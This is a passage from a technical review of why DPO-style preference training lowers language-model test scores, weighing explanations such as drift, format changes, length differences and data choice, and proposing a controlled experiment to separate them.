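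Taking only the rejected responses from the current model may not be enough. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that DPO then nearly reduces to supervised training on the chosen responses. At the start, all pairs have a weight of one half, so the rejected half of the gradient is proportional to the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own responses. That average is zero:

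$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The only remaining effects are pressure to raise the probability of the chosen responses and a pull back towards the reference model, which begins as the two models diverge. If the chosen responses come from a source other than the model, it can drift just as it does in supervised fine-tuning.

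Many preference datasets use the model's own responses for both halves of each pair, but developers usually sample them once, before training, so the pairs become outdated as the model changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) identifies fixed datasets as a source of distribution shift and studies a version of DPO that samples new responses for each batch. One-time sampling doesn't prevent every loss. In the HyPO experiments, DPO lowered the arithmetic scores of both Instruct models, even though they trained on pairs of their own responses.

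### Answer format, style and the choice of data

A lower score may also mean that the model has changed how it writes its answers without losing knowledge. In Yuan's extraction task, accuracy under exact matching fell to 61.6% at a margin of about 3, mostly because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

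Format errors explain less of the loss on query sorting. At the end of training, the model produced an invalid category for 10.6% of queries and a valid but wrong one for 25.8%. The invalid categories were often invented labels in the right style, such as one for total revenues in a particular quarter.

The MMLU results of Im and colleagues may have a similar problem. Their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.3% before preference training, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 65.7% for the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Different prompts or scoring probably explain much of that gap. N-SimPO then raised the score by 8.5 points, which is far more than a model could plausibly gain in exam knowledge from one pass over chat preferences. If part of that gain comes from a change in how the model gives its answers, part of the losses on other tests could have the same cause.

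Differences in response length may also explain the losses. When Kim and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, the average loss of ability was 0.38 points in the group with the smallest differences and 2.19 points in the group with the largest. The loss didn't rise steadily across the groups in between, but the pattern was much clearer than for similarity to test material, which showed no trend.

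Finally, the capability loss depends on the preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared DPO datasets on 12 general tests and two coding tests. TuluDPO gave the best average for both Llama and Qwen, while a dataset of programming pairs mainly improved coding and did worse on mathematics and reasoning. *AIR* (2025) varied the data while keeping the training settings and number of pairs fixed. Better annotation, higher-quality responses, moderate label gaps and more careful prompt selection together raised average performance by 5.3 points. This gain is larger than any of the average losses Im and colleagues found with DPO, so the loss measured on one dataset may be a poor guide to the loss on another.

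### Predictions and results

The next table compares what each explanation predicts for test scores with the results so far. "Drift" includes ordinary forgetting.

| Change to training | If easy pairs do harm | If easy pairs are useful | If displaced probability does harm | If drift does harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove separated pairs | better | worse | better if their rejected responses were very unlikely | better only if the model moves less | GQA better, SeedBench worse |
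| Push separated pairs less, or cap the push | better | worse | somewhat better | better only if the model moves less | DA-DPO better; IPO worst of seven methods in the tests by Deng and colleagues |
| Keep the chosen response likely | little change | little change | better | better if this limits movement | DPO-Positive better; supervised loss and N-SimPO mixed |
| Train on fresh responses from the model | little change | little change | better | better | less forgetting, but in reinforcement learning |

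No explanation matches every result. Drift comes closest, partly because it makes weaker predictions. Unless someone measures how far the model moves, almost any remedy can be said to work by limiting that movement. The claim that easy pairs are useful explains the capability results worst, but Liu and colleagues based it on chat quality. Other selection studies also rely on chat quality. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with wide label gaps gave better chat results, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for pairs with small gaps in implicit reward. The two papers define easy pairs differently.

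### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would remove only separated pairs and hold constant how far the model moves. It could start from one model and one preference dataset, with the pairs grouped by which response the reference model ranks higher and by how large that response's lead is. One group of runs would train on all pairs, a second would leave out the pairs with a large lead for the chosen response, and a third would leave out the same number of other pairs with similar lengths, label gaps and topics. A fourth could keep every pair but stop its gradient once its reward margin passed 2, which would separate the effect of including an easy pair from the effect of continuing to widen its margin.

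The comparison then needs checkpoints from each run that match in total change in weights and in KL divergence from the reference model on new prompts. Researchers could find these by saving many checkpoints per run, at several learning rates. Scoring should accept correct answers in any reasonable format. The comparison also needs several seeds, because accuracy on Yuan's query-sorting task ranged from 49% to 77% across eight runs with identical settings.

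If the runs without separated pairs kept more ability at the same distance, those pairs would be causing harm beyond drift. If all the runs lost the same amount at the same distance, drift would be the better explanation. If the losses followed the number of very unlikely rejected tokens, whichever pairs they came from, that would point to squeezing.

None of the studies above ran this comparison. Kim and colleagues came closest for text models. They could do much of it by splitting their highest-risk group into pairs the model ranked correctly and pairs it misranked, then comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence.
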